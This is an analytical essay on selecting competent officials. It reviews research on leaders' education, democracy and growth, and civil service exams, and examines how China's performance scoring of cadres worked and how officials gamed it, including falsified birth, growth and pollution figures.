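Plato expected elections to reward skill at taking power more than skill at governing. Education is a crude measure of competence, but by that measure democracies do better than he feared. Besley and Reynal-Querol's *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, a study of more than 1,400 national leaders between 1848 and 2004, found that democracies were about 20 percent more likely than autocracies to select highly educated leaders. That estimate accounts for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time. Voters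 may be part of the reason. *Do voters prefer educated candidates?* found that in US House elections from 2002 to 2012, candidates with more education won more votes.

Sweden has better measures of ability. Its military tested men at 18, giving them an intelligence score and, if that was high enough, a leadership score based on a psychologist's evaluation. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to records of municipal politicians. On average, the politicians were significantly smarter and better leaders than the population. The difference remained after accounting for family background, so privilege alone did not explain it. Their parents' incomes and social classes also closely matched those of the population, so Sweden had little need to choose between able and representative politicians.

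The men took the tests at 18, so nobody could have adjusted the scores to win a nomination. The main limits are that the tests covered only men and that Sweden is a rich country with strong parties. Dal Bó and colleagues do not compare how well more and less able politicians governed.

In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used deaths in office to estimate how much individual national leaders affect growth, since the timing of a natural death is close to random. According to *Leader Value Added*, they found that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and one equally far below average subtracts as much. If that is right, choosing good leaders matters a great deal, and so does being able to remove bad ones.

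*Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) extended this method to education, using data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004. In its main comparison, as quoted in a 2011 blog post of the same title, growth fell by an average of 0.713 points after a country lost a leader with a postgraduate degree, but by only 0.05 points after it lost one without.

The leaders' education is not random, even if their deaths are. Countries that choose leaders with doctorates probably differ in other ways, and those differences could make a sudden change of leader more harmful.

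Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu reached a different conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They studied national leaders, members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors whose towns the government had audited at random. Politicians with college degrees did about as well as those without, or worse. They did not govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or prove less corrupt. The two studies use different education cutoffs, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they suggest that a degree is a poor proxy for competence in office. A town that required one would have little evidence that it was getting better leaders.

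### Who should pick the candidates?

Party leaders usually know more about candidates than voters do, but they may also care more about loyalty. In *An experiment in candidate selection*, Casey, Kamara and Meriggi (2021) worked with both major parties in Sierra Leone to randomly vary how much say voters had in choosing parliamentary candidates. Giving voters more say made parties more likely to choose the candidate voters liked best. It also favored candidates with stronger records of providing public goods, contrary to what advocates of expert selection would expect.

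This is some of the best evidence here, because the researchers assigned the procedures at random and Casey and colleagues registered the study in advance, which made it harder to report only flattering results. But it concerns who got the nomination, not how well the winners governed. It also compares voters with party insiders, who are a particular, self-interested kind of expert, so an independent examination might have done better than either.

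### Democracy and growth

The broadest comparison is between whole systems of government. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20 percent in the long run. Dictatorships often collapse during economic crises, so new democracies tend to start out poor, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. The study therefore adjusts for each country's permanent characteristics and for the path of its GDP before the change. It gets similar results from two other methods, one of which uses regional waves of democratization to predict when a country's system will change.

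Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years but are about 20 percent richer after 25. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest the gains come from more investment and schooling, economic reforms, better public services and less unrest.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that poor countries have to postpone democracy to grow. It is weaker evidence against rule by the competent, because the comparison is with actual autocracies, most of which didn't choose their rulers for ability. China may be the most important exception, since it has promoted officials partly on their economic performance. A country-level average also can't show whether the effect comes from elections or from other parts of democracy, such as courts or a free press, which an epistocracy might keep.

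### Administrators and the people who set their aims

Almost every democracy already chooses some officials by measured competence. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced exams for some US federal jobs that politicians had previously given to supporters, and two studies of it show that selecting officials this way doesn't always improve results. Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu found in *Strengthening State Capacity* (2024) that the reform reduced postal delivery errors and raised productivity. The improvement was greatest in election years, when politicians would otherwise have replaced many staff, so much of the benefit seems to have come from keeping experienced workers, not just from finding cleverer ones.

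In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2024), Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez found that exams in the customs service brought in employees with better professional backgrounds and reduced turnover, but did not make collecting revenue more cost-effective. Customs houses also hired more people into jobs that were exempt from the exam. Managers who want to reward a friend can often avoid a test this way.

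A separate question is which posts should be elected at all. Alexander Whalley, in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (2013), studied elected and appointed city treasurers in California. Appointing treasurers rather than electing them reduced cities' borrowing costs by 13 to 23 percent. Borrowing costs are a good test of technical skill because nearly everyone wants the city to borrow cheaply.

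Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) that American states that elected their utility regulators had policies more favorable to consumers than states that appointed them. They argue that voters rarely choose a governor because of electricity prices, so a governor who appoints the regulator can please the industry without losing many votes. An elected regulator has to face voters on that issue alone. Lower prices are not always better, since a utility that earns too little may neglect maintenance. But how to divide the cost among current customers, future customers and shareholders is a question about aims, and elections changed the answer in the public's favor.

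The head of the town's water authority does both kinds of work. Testing tap water for lead resembles a treasurer's job, and setting the price of water resembles a regulator's. On this evidence, the town should hire its chemists by examination, protect them from dismissal after each election, and let an official whom residents can vote out set the price.

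## What happened when China promoted officials on performance scores?

China is probably the best candidate for an autocracy that has chosen its officials for ability. Starting with a trial in 1988, the Communist Party has graded local officials partly on numerical results, and the economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2019. Some economists and philosophers think the grading helped cause this growth. They argue that the Party promoted officials who delivered growth, so able people rose and everyone else worked harder. The grading itself is undisputed, but researchers have argued for twenty years over whether the scores decide who gets promoted.

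### How the scoring works

Below the central government, China has provinces, cities, counties and townships. A Party secretary runs each of them, and a government head, such as a governor or mayor, ranks second. Under the target responsibility system, the level above gives these officials written targets, and their careers partly depend on the results. Each level passes part of its own targets down, so a city with a growth target sets growth targets for its counties. Since 1984 each level has controlled appointments one level down, rather than two, so the people who set a county leader's targets also decide whether that leader is promoted.

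Point scores are most detailed for lower-level officials. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) describes how Wenzhou, a city on the east coast, scored its county leaders in 2006. Economic targets were worth 52 points out of 100, including nine for GDP and its growth, nine for government revenue and six for investment. Political and social targets were worth the other 48, including seven for social stability and five each for public health and birth control. That year Wenzhou's province, Zhejiang, did not apply the system to its city leaders, and Su and Tao found no evidence of point scores for provincial leaders anywhere.

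Officials treat some targets as hard and others as soft. A hard target, such as GDP growth, is a number that superiors watch closely. A soft one, such as improving cultural life, is vague enough that officials can miss it with little consequence. A few targets also carry a "one-vote veto", which means that failing one cancels success on everything else. Laiwu District in Shandong province scored its township leaders out of 1,000 points in 2017, with 100 for attracting investment and 230 for building up the Party. Its eight veto items included family planning, workplace safety, pollution and deaths in large fires, but none concerned growth. A leader with 990 points could still fail the assessment if people died in one large fire.

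Colleagues and subordinates meet to rate the official on virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity, and the points inform only the achievement rating. The Party committee one level up then grades the official "excellent", "competent", "basically competent" or "incompetent". Nearly all officials get one of the top two grades. In Gansu province in 2021, 98.92 percent of 2,038 leading officials did.

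National rules connect these ratings to promotion only loosely. An official rated "excellent" three years in a row gets some preference over equally qualified rivals, but the Party's separate rules on promotion do not require a high rating. Bad ratings matter more, since a candidate for a higher post drops out of consideration if fewer than two thirds of the votes from colleagues and subordinates are "excellent" or "competent".

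The higher-level Party committee makes the final choice in private, sometimes after hearing from retired leaders, and the public does not learn whom it passed over. Since 2000 the Party's central personnel office, the Organization Department, has urged local committees to publish the names of officials they plan to promote so that people can object, but not all committees do. When Cangxi County in Sichuan published such a list in 2018, it described the achievements of ten people in line for township leadership posts but mentioned a top merit ranking for only one.

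Age also limits promotion. Yi's *Political Structure and Balance of Power* puts the last real chance of promotion at about 55 for a city's Party secretary and 53 or 54 for a mayor. Officials also have to serve a minimum time at each rank, so someone who starts late can become too old for promotion, however good their scores are.

### The tournament and the China model

The best-known test of the "promotion tournament" theory is *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), by the economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou. It studied provincial Party secretaries and governors from 1979 to 1995 and found that leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to rise into the national leadership. A follow-up extended the data to 2002 and found that growth still predicted promotion when each leader's record was compared with those of neighboring provinces and of the same province's previous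 leader.

The theory is attractive because a tournament could both move able people upward and give everyone else a reason to try harder. Comparing provinces also removes some of the luck, since a national boom lifts every province and gives no leader an advantage.

Local luck remains, however, and it is a bigger problem than it looks. Suppose one city leader adds one percentage point more to annual growth than a rival, and local luck moves each city's annual growth with a standard deviation of two points. The better leader then has the higher average growth only about 64 percent of the time after one year and 73 percent after three, and it takes about 13 years to reach 90 percent. The provincial leaders in Su and Tao's data had been in their posts for about three years on average. A tournament that judges people on a single post will often promote the wrong person, though a Party that tracks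 officials over their whole careers could do much better.

The political theorist Daniel Bell makes long observation of officials central to his broader defense of political meritocracy in *The China Model* (2015). He argues that voters in a large country have little reason to inform themselves, and that elected leaders neglect people who have no vote, such as future generations. A political meritocracy would instead use examinations and decades of appraised service to find leaders of high intellect, social skill and virtue. Bell would keep elections in villages, where people know the candidates, allow experiments in the middle tiers, and reserve meritocracy for the top, where the decisions are hardest. *Transitional meritocracy* makes a similar case, judging the governance record relatively successful and treating the management of cadres as a key element of that record.

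Bell is right that China's leaders have unusual experience when they reach the top. More than 80 percent of Politburo members since the 1990s had first held a post in at least one province, and a province can have as many people as a large European country. But the value of a long series of promotions depends on why the officials were promoted.

### What predicts a promotion

Near the top of the party, the evidence suggests that connections mattered more than growth. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, estimates how members of the Central Committee ranked between 1982 and 2002. The committee is the body of a few hundred senior officials from which the Politburo comes, and a member's rank in it depends on vote counts that top leaders can shape. Growth and revenue in a member's province made no difference to rank. In 2002, five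 years after Deng Xiaoping's death, members with ties to him through birthplace, college or work ranked 14 percentile points above the average member. Ties to Jiang Zemin, who was just stepping down as leader, brought no visible advantage.

Performance and connections could also work together. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim argue in *Political Selection in China* (2015) that a leader who fears rivals can still run a contest for growth if the contestants are loyal. They found that between 1993 and 2009 faster growth raised a provincial leader's chance of promotion only if the leader had ties to the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of people who run the Party. Their data, which *Promotion through Connections* (2017) reuses, cover 187 officials and 258 spells in office, 26 percent of which ended in promotion. That leaves only about 67 promotions for comparing connected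 with unconnected officials and fast with slow growers. According to Su and Tao, other researchers have not reproduced the result.

Performance seems to matter more at lower levels of government. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan compared provinces, cities and counties from 1999 to 2007 in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018). Good economic results improved county leaders' chances of promotion, had no clear effect for city leaders, and hurt the chances of provincial Party secretaries. The economist Michael Wiebe later reran the county analysis with more conventional methods, and the finding held. One explanation is that county leaders don't threaten anyone in Beijing, so their superiors can safely reward results.

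Scores seem to count most in counties, where residents know their officials and could judge them directly. This fits poorly with Bell's view that meritocracy belongs mostly at the top of government.

Even when economic growth helps officials win promotion, it may not help enough. Zeng and Wong's *Time Is Power* (2020) measured how long city and county leaders waited for promotion, because officials who rise too slowly reach the age limit for promotion. Leaders with good economic records waited less, but generally not enough to avoid the age limit. For example, cutting the wait from eight years to seven doesn't help an official who will reach the limit in six.

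Su and Tao's study, the longest, covers every provincial Party secretary and governor from 1978 to 2020. In an average year, 10.7 percent of them were promoted. A leader whose province grew one standard deviation faster than the national average was 0.3 percentage points less likely to be promoted, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about 2 points less likely to 1.5 points more likely, so the data rule out a large benefit from growth but not a small one. Officials who had previously worked with the current top leader were 7.5 points more likely to be promoted.

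Su and Tao then compared the same officials with and without a tie to the top leader, since a tie can begin or end when the leader changes. A governor who had once worked with Hu Jintao, for example, gained such a tie in 2002, when Hu became party leader. The estimated advantage from a tie is 17.5 points. The margin of error is wide, from roughly five to thirty points, because only about a tenth of the observations involve a tie.

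| Study | Officials | Years | Did growth help? | Did connections help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Provincial leaders | 1979–1995 | Yes | Not tested |
| Shih and colleagues | Central Committee members | 1982–2002 | No | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues | Provincial leaders | 1993–2009 | Only with connections | Not on their own |
| Landry and colleagues | Provincial, city and county leaders | 1999–2007 | In counties only | For Party secretaries of provinces and counties |
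| *Time Is Power* | City and county leaders | 1997–2016 | Yes, but rarely enough | Not tested |
| Su and Tao | Provincial leaders | 1978–2020 | No | Yes, through shared work |

Pooled research is more favorable to the tournament theory. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 60 studies in its industry briefing *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry*. The meta-analysis found that economic performance had the strongest correlation with promotion, environmental performance had only secondary effects, and social stability had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that growth counted for more than the other kinds of performance studied. It does not settle whether growth counted for more than connections, because the ranking that MERICS reports covers only kinds of performance. Errors in the pooled studies also carry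 over into the meta-analysis.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies contain errors. In 2010 Su, Tao and two colleagues corrected mistakes in the data behind Li and Zhou's finding and could not reproduce it. Wiebe did the same for several studies of city leaders. In *Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth* (2015), Yao and Zhang used leaders who moved between cities to separate a leader's contribution from what the city would have achieved anyway. This measures ability much better than raw growth does. They found that leaders affect growth and that ability helped older leaders win promotion. Wiebe found that the promotion result disappeared without two control variables that should have made little difference.

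Some positive findings are recent. Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, measured how far each city's growth exceeded its official target and found that one extra point raised its leader's probability of promotion by 9 to 10 percent. If that is a proportional increase, as is usual in this kind of model, a leader's chance of promotion would rise from 10 percent to about 11 percent. A smaller study could easily miss an effect of that size.

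Results also depend on the period studied. Mei and Zhai (2018), in *“政绩出官”可持续吗?*, followed the mayors of 16 large cities from 1982 to 2011 and found that those with better economic results were more likely to be promoted. By decade, the relationship was positive but insignificant in the first, positive and significant in the second, and slightly negative and insignificant in the third. They suggest that promotion on growth was an innovation that spread and then lost its advantage. Sixteen cities is a small sample to split by decade, but a rule that held mainly in the 1990s would explain why studies of different years disagree. Whether the rule held for provinces in the 1990s is uncertain. A 2022 study by Yumin Sheng found that growth helped provincial leaders only under Jiang Zemin, whose era covers that decade, while Su and Tao's estimate for the same era is negative.

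Researchers also disagree about what counts as a connection. One team found that factional ties raise the promotion chances of Central Committee members, while another found that personal ties to Politburo members lower them by 5 to 9 percentage points. The second team compared people from the same college or birthplace, since graduates of Tsinghua University, for instance, might do well because of their ability and not because they know other graduates. That adjustment is sensible, but the result may also reflect the period studied. The data reach back to the 1950s, and Mao was unusually hostile to factions other than his own.

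The hardest problem is that growth and connections affect each other. A patron can send money and projects to a protégé's province, which then grows faster. The Party can also post people it already intends to promote to places with good prospects. In Shanghai, 68 percent of the officials who held the top two posts between 1978 and 2020 won promotion, against 11 percent in Ningxia, a poor region in the northwest. Differences in ability alone can't plausibly explain that gap.

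Defenders of the tournament have one good reply to the finding that growth doesn't affect the promotion of provincial leaders. If counties and cities promote on results, everyone who reaches a province has already passed several tests, and the remaining differences among them may be too small to detect. Similarly, height does little to separate good professional basketball players from bad ones, though it has a lot to do with who becomes a professional. But this reply holds only if scores matter at every step, and the evidence is weakest for cities.

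Studies differ in so many ways that even summaries of the literature contradict each other. Zeng Xiangquan, Li Zhi and Wang Hui (2020), in *官员晋升机制与经济社会发展*, conclude that most research supports the tournament theory, in which officials compete for promotion on economic results. Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023), in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, count more studies against it than for it. The most defensible reading is that economic results helped county leaders win promotion, perhaps helped city leaders in some periods, and did little for provincial leaders, for whom a link to the top leader mattered much more.

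### What targets do without promotion

The tournament theory also predicts that officials with more to gain from promotion will govern differently. Pang and colleagues tested this for city leaders between 2000 and 2015 and found that competition for promotion had no significant effect on how they governed. For example, leaders with good promotion prospects did not spend more on infrastructure.

Targets can still steer officials by showing them what their superiors want. In *地方领导干部激励机制的运作与绩效*, Zuo analyzed more than 600 local appraisal rules and found no strong link between meeting targets and either annual ratings or promotion. But where the rules gave social targets more weight, the share of government spending that went to people's welfare grew more. This is a correlation, and places that already planned to spend more on welfare may have rewritten their rules to match. Still, it suggests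 that the weights on a score sheet can matter even when the score has little effect on an official's career. Su and Tao report that Li-An Zhou now accepts that appraisals may not affect promotion, and proposes that the honor or embarrassment of a ranking may be enough to motivate officials. In his review, *晋升锦标赛*, Zhou still defends the tournament theory against what he considers misunderstandings.

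When asked, people also rank performance below some other qualities. In *选贤任能视角下党政干部选拔的素质观模型*, Xiao and Zhang (2023) asked 1,288 people to choose between imaginary candidates for junior posts. Political quality and morals weighed most, followed by ability, then past performance, with education and work history last. This order matches the Party's slogan of putting virtue first, so some respondents may have given the approved answer. But "political quality" includes loyalty to the Party, which cannot be inferred from growth figures.

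### Scorers who answer to no voters

China's record is a poor test of rule by the most competent people, because its top leaders never bound themselves to the scores. Su and Tao think this was predictable. A ruler who promoted strictly by formula would lose the power to appoint allies, and rulers need allies to survive when they can't rely on elections to settle who governs. They also think able officials are riskier to promote, since rivals will offer more to win them over. They cite the finding that only 44 percent of officials with ties to the top leader had a college education, against 57 percent of the rest. That evidence is thin, because some of the connected officials were Deng's comrades from the revolution, who had spent their student years fighting.

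Elected politicians also reward friends, as they did with American postmaster jobs before the civil service reforms of 1883. But if a town council scored its water chief on lead levels and then promoted the mayor's cousin instead, residents could vote the council out. Residents of Wenzhou cannot vote out a committee that ignores a county leader's score.

The same gap appears in the enforcement of targets. In 2007 the central government made environmental targets veto items, which should have given city leaders a strong reason to limit pollution. A working paper by Tao, Su and two colleagues used satellite images to measure fine particles in the air over Chinese cities. Cities whose Party secretary had ties to the provincial secretary had dirtier air, and the difference grew after 2007. The new penalty seems to have mattered less to leaders who had ties to the people deciding whether to apply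 it. Firms in those cities also spent more on gifts, dining and travel, presumably to keep officials' favor. Software such as Smart Red Cloud could make the scores more detailed, but the same people would still decide whether to apply the penalty.

Performance scoring pushed officials to enforce birth limits, even by coercion. The Party made family planning a veto target, so one failure could cancel an official's other achievements. Local officials sometimes enforced the limits with forced abortions and sterilizations, which counted as good performance under the scoring system. The families could not vote on the target or remove the people who set it. Their objections could hurt an official's score mainly by leading to petitions or unrest. Laiwu's 1,000 points include 40 for handling petitions and 20 for maintaining social stability, but none for whether residents wanted the policies. National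 rules from 2019 tell assessors to consider how the public feels about local development, but let the assessors judge what the public feels.

Some Chinese officials have acted differently because they depended on the people they governed. Qi Zhang and Mingxing Liu (2019) studied counties in Zhejiang after the Communist victory in 1949. Officials who had arrived with the army from the north had powerful patrons in the province and in Beijing. Former guerrillas from the area had lost their patrons in factional struggles, so they needed local support to survive political campaigns. They won it by shielding local traders and workshops from the state's hostility to private business, and their counties had stronger private economies when market reforms began. Officials with patrons could close such businesses to prove their loyalty, with little risk to their own positions.

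## How were the scores gamed, and can better measurement stop it?

The former guerrillas in Zhejiang depended on neighbors who could see how they governed. Superiors who judge officials from a distance have to rely on numbers, which the officials often supply themselves.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who studied Britain's failure to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. He concluded that a statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that this happens because people behave differently when they know somebody will use their data to control them.

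Gaming, or raising a score without improving what the score stands for, takes three main forms. Suppose the town grades its water chief on lead readings and on how much the authority invests. The chief could falsify the lead readings by throwing out the worst samples. He or she could also neglect whatever the town doesn't measure, such as the state of the pumps, or choose projects for show, such as spending the investment budget on a handsome headquarters instead of replacing lead pipes. A second test of the water would expose the falsified readings but not the neglect or the headquarters, because in those cases the reported figures are accurate.

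### What gaming does to selection

Suppose an official's score is the sum of ability and manipulation, which vary independently across officials. The correlation between score and ability is then σA / √(σA² + σM²), where σA and σM are the standard deviations of ability and manipulation. If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. If manipulation's is twice as large, the correlation is 1/√5, or 0.45. The last column of the table gives the average result when ten officials compete and the top scorer wins, assuming ability and manipulation both follow a bell curve.

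| Spread of manipulation, relative to ability | Correlation of score with ability | Winner's ability, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Half | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| Equal | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| Twice | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Even in the last row, the winner is more able than average, so a badly gamed contest still selects for ability better than a lottery. But that winner is 1.38 standard deviations above average at manipulation and only 0.69 above average in ability, and will go on to supervise other people's figures.

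Manipulation distorts the ranking when some counties inflate their figures more than others. If every county adds two points to its growth rate, the ranking stays the same, although the figures still mislead anyone who relies on them. The assumption that manipulation is independent of ability may be wrong. If abler officials tend to manipulate more, with a correlation of 0.5, the figure of 0.71 rises to 0.87. If they tend to manipulate less, with a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.50.

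### Births and growth on paper

China's one-child policy allows an unusually direct test of whether officials gamed their scores, because researchers can count the children later. In *The limits of meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2019) studied mayors in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Each mayor reported the city's rate of natural increase, the birth rate minus the death rate, and provincial leaders compared it with a target. Among mayors who met the target, reporting one person fewer per 1,000 raised the chance of promotion by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of about 13 percent. A mayor would have had to raise the city's GDP by 10 percent to gain as much. Among mayors who missed the target, the size of the miss made no clear difference.

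Suárez Serrato and colleagues then calculated birth rates from census records, which the mayors could not adjust. By that measure, better performance did not improve a mayor's chances of promotion. They conclude that the provinces were trying to promote able mayors but in effect promoted mayors at random.

That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The estimate for reported results barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. Census records also measure births in a given year imperfectly, which would weaken their link with promotion even if the provinces had rewarded real results. Still, mayors misreported less when an audit was more likely, which suggests they were cheating deliberately. Provincial leaders seem to have been sincere in using the reported figures to judge mayors, because they gave the figures less weight in provinces where larger fluctuations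 in migration and birth rates made them less informative.

Gao (2015), in *Pernicious Manipulation of Performance Measures in China's Cadre Evaluation System*, distinguishes pernicious gaming, which sacrifices the public interest to meet a target, from benign gaming. A false birth report, for example, might be benign if it spared a family a forced abortion. Gao blames pernicious gaming on targets imposed from above combined with strong rewards for meeting them. Gao argues that, in practice, the system almost forces officials to misrepresent their performance, even when they know this harms the public.

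Growth figures are easier to falsify than births, since no later census can count GDP. A county's statistics bureau depends on the county's leaders for its staff and budget, so the officials judged on the growth figure control the people who calculate it. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, reports that the leaders' methods include telling the bureau to make up numbers, having firms overstate their income or pay extra tax that the government later returns, and double-counting local firms' subsidiaries elsewhere. In January 2018, Caixin Global's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* reported that several provincial and city officials had confessed to inflating revenue, industrial output and GDP, under pressure from the central government.

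*Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, a study of Chinese cities, finds that leaders exaggerate their performance more as their first term goes on, and most in its last year, and that doing so improves their chance of promotion. Leaders also exaggerate more when their rivals do. They hold back partly because a high figure this year brings a higher target next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. Soviet factory directors understood this, so a wise one exceeded the plan by 5 percent but never by 25.

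Nian tested whether independent checks reduce exaggeration. In 2005 the National Bureau of Statistics placed survey teams in 40 percent of counties to collect data such as prices and grain output, and in 2009 it also told them to check local statistics. The Bureau appointed and funded the teams itself. Nian compared reported growth with growth in the brightness of each county's lights at night. After 2009, exaggeration fell by 0.58 percentage points in counties with a team relative to counties without one, or about 5 percent of the average reported growth rate. The checks worked less well where they were probably most needed, in counties with weak institutions and in those where leaders had more to gain from promotion.

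When checks made it harder to fake growth, leaders seem to have worked harder to produce it. Their plans put more emphasis on attracting business, bank lending grew, more firms opened, and residents trusted local officials more. The plans did not put more emphasis on social welfare, because the checks kept growth as the target and only made officials pursue it more honestly.

### Growth that officials bought

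Officials can also raise GDP without falsifying figures, by borrowing money and building things. Construction counts toward GDP when it happens, whether or not anyone uses the result. SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief from a research center at Stanford University, summarizes a 2025 study by Jeffery Chang, Yuheng Wang and Wei Xiong of what local governments did after 2010 when growth fell short of its target. For each percentage point of shortfall, provinces increased infrastructure investment by about 0.4 percent of their GDP, and cities added debt worth 0.76 percent of GDP. The average city fell short by a total of 18.4 points between 2011 and 2019, which implies extra debt of about 14 percent of GDP (18.4 × 0.76).

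Some of this debt may be ordinary stimulus, since any government might borrow more in a slowdown. But national growth landed within about half a point of the target almost every year, which is very steady for such a large economy. Reported growth also stopped matching other signs of prosperity. From 2002 to 2008, firms' revenue grew faster in provinces where GDP grew faster, but from 2011 to 2019 there was almost no relationship between the two. Superiors who promoted officials based on growth in the later period were therefore learning very little about the local economy.

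Some of the money went into projects for show. Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted in The Star's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?*, recalls officials who pursued electric vehicles, AI and tourist attractions to display support for the government's priorities, without considering local conditions. Some places still have debts from similar projects a decade ago. Short terms make such projects tempting, because a leader can take credit for the opening and leave the debt to a successor.

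Neglect is harder to detect, but Cao, Weng and colleagues found an example in daily air quality records from Chinese cities. In *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, they studied officials who had to meet a minimum standard for clean air but cared more about economic growth because it did more for their careers. Once a city was certain to meet the standard, its air became significantly worse. The air tended to improve in cities that were already certain to fail, perhaps because officials wanted to show that they had tried.

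### Targets and votes in democracies

Elected governments have the same trouble with targets. In 2001 Tony Blair's government began publishing star ratings for England's public health services, based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Reported results improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody waiting for planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

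Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming behind these figures. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others had to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, so they put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

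Patient surveys suggest that waits in emergency departments improved, but by less than reported. The share of patients who said they had waited less than four hours rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96 percent. Bevan and Hood don't argue for abolishing targets, because the alternatives also have well-known problems.

An election is also a kind of score, and governments can game it by spending more beforehand. *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27* (Afonso, Alves and Leal, 2026) found that between 2000 and 2024, European Union countries raised spending other than debt interest by about 0.49 percent of GDP in the year before an election. It found no such rise around early elections, which leave governments less time to plan. Highly indebted countries and coalition governments showed more restraint. *Political Budget Cycles*, a meta-analysis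 of 58 studies, concludes that leaders manipulate budgets to win reelection, but that scholars have significantly exaggerated how much.

If a government borrowed the whole 0.49 percent at each election and cut the spending afterward, two elections in nine years would add about 1 percent of GDP to its debt. That is far less than the 14 percent that Chang and colleagues attribute to growth targets in China. The comparison is rough, because spending that starts before an election often continues after it.

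Democracies also have more people who are free to look for gaming and publish what they find. In England these included national auditors, the doctors' association and a parliamentary committee. Even so, nobody systematically audited the hospitals' figures, and Bevan and Hood suggest that the government may have preferred not to look.

### What a better instrument can fix

China's air monitors are the best evidence that technology can reduce gaming. Suspecting that local officials tampered with pollution readings, the government introduced automatic monitors, and cities switched to them on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and just after a switch. Reported levels of PM10, inhalable particles up to ten micrometers across, rose 35 percent immediately and stayed higher.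 If the air didn't change, the old figures had been about a quarter too low.

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced this result and found that it held up with different weather data and more flexible statistical controls. They also checked satellite data for a sudden change in pollution, which would have meant that the air really had become dirtier. They found none in the full sample, and one too small to matter in part of it.

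False figures had harmed residents as well as misled superiors. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, so people had apparently gone without protection because they trusted the official numbers. In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found that underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Leaders of the dirtiest cities therefore gained the most from the old figures, while residents breathing the worst air were the most misinformed.

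The monitors worked because they took control of the numbers away from the people being graded. China's leaders have used the same principle elsewhere. *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016) describes how higher authorities collect raw data without going through local officials.

Accurate reports do not stop neglect. A monitor can record that the air got worse after a city met its target, but the city's leaders lose nothing as a result. A prize for every additional clean day would remove the incentive to stop at the target, though officials might then ignore a pollutant that the monitors don't measure.

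Better measurement also doesn't change who chooses the target. Accurate birth counts would have helped provincial leaders find mayors who were good at enforcing the one-child policy. They would also have stopped mayors from protecting families by filing false reports. When a target is harmful, accurate figures can make things worse for the people it affects.

### Catching dishonesty before it reaches office

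Falsifying a score takes a willingness to cheat, so a government might do better to screen out dishonest people before they become officials. Liu, Peng and Wang (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, ran plagiarism-detection software on more than half a million Chinese graduate dissertations. The most common official limit for granting a degree is a plagiarism rate of 15 percent. Among public officials, 19 percent exceeded it, as did 14 percent of comparable people in the private sector. Officials above the limit were promoted 10 to 15 percent faster than other officials, even after the researchers adjusted for seniority, experience and education.

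Liu and colleagues also studied judges, because courts assign similar cases to different judges more or less at random. Judges who had plagiarized ruled more often in favor of well-connected litigants and faced more appeals. New judges mentored by plagiarists gradually came to rule as their mentors did.

Plagiarism seems a reasonable indicator of dishonesty, because people in a separate survey who had plagiarized also cheated more in tasks that rewarded cheating. Still, copying a dissertation is not the same as inventing a growth figure. Liu and colleagues note that other research finds the Chinese state selects for ability too. We would expect a system to pick people who are both abler and less honest than average if scores were gamed, though dishonesty could also help a career in ways unrelated to scores.

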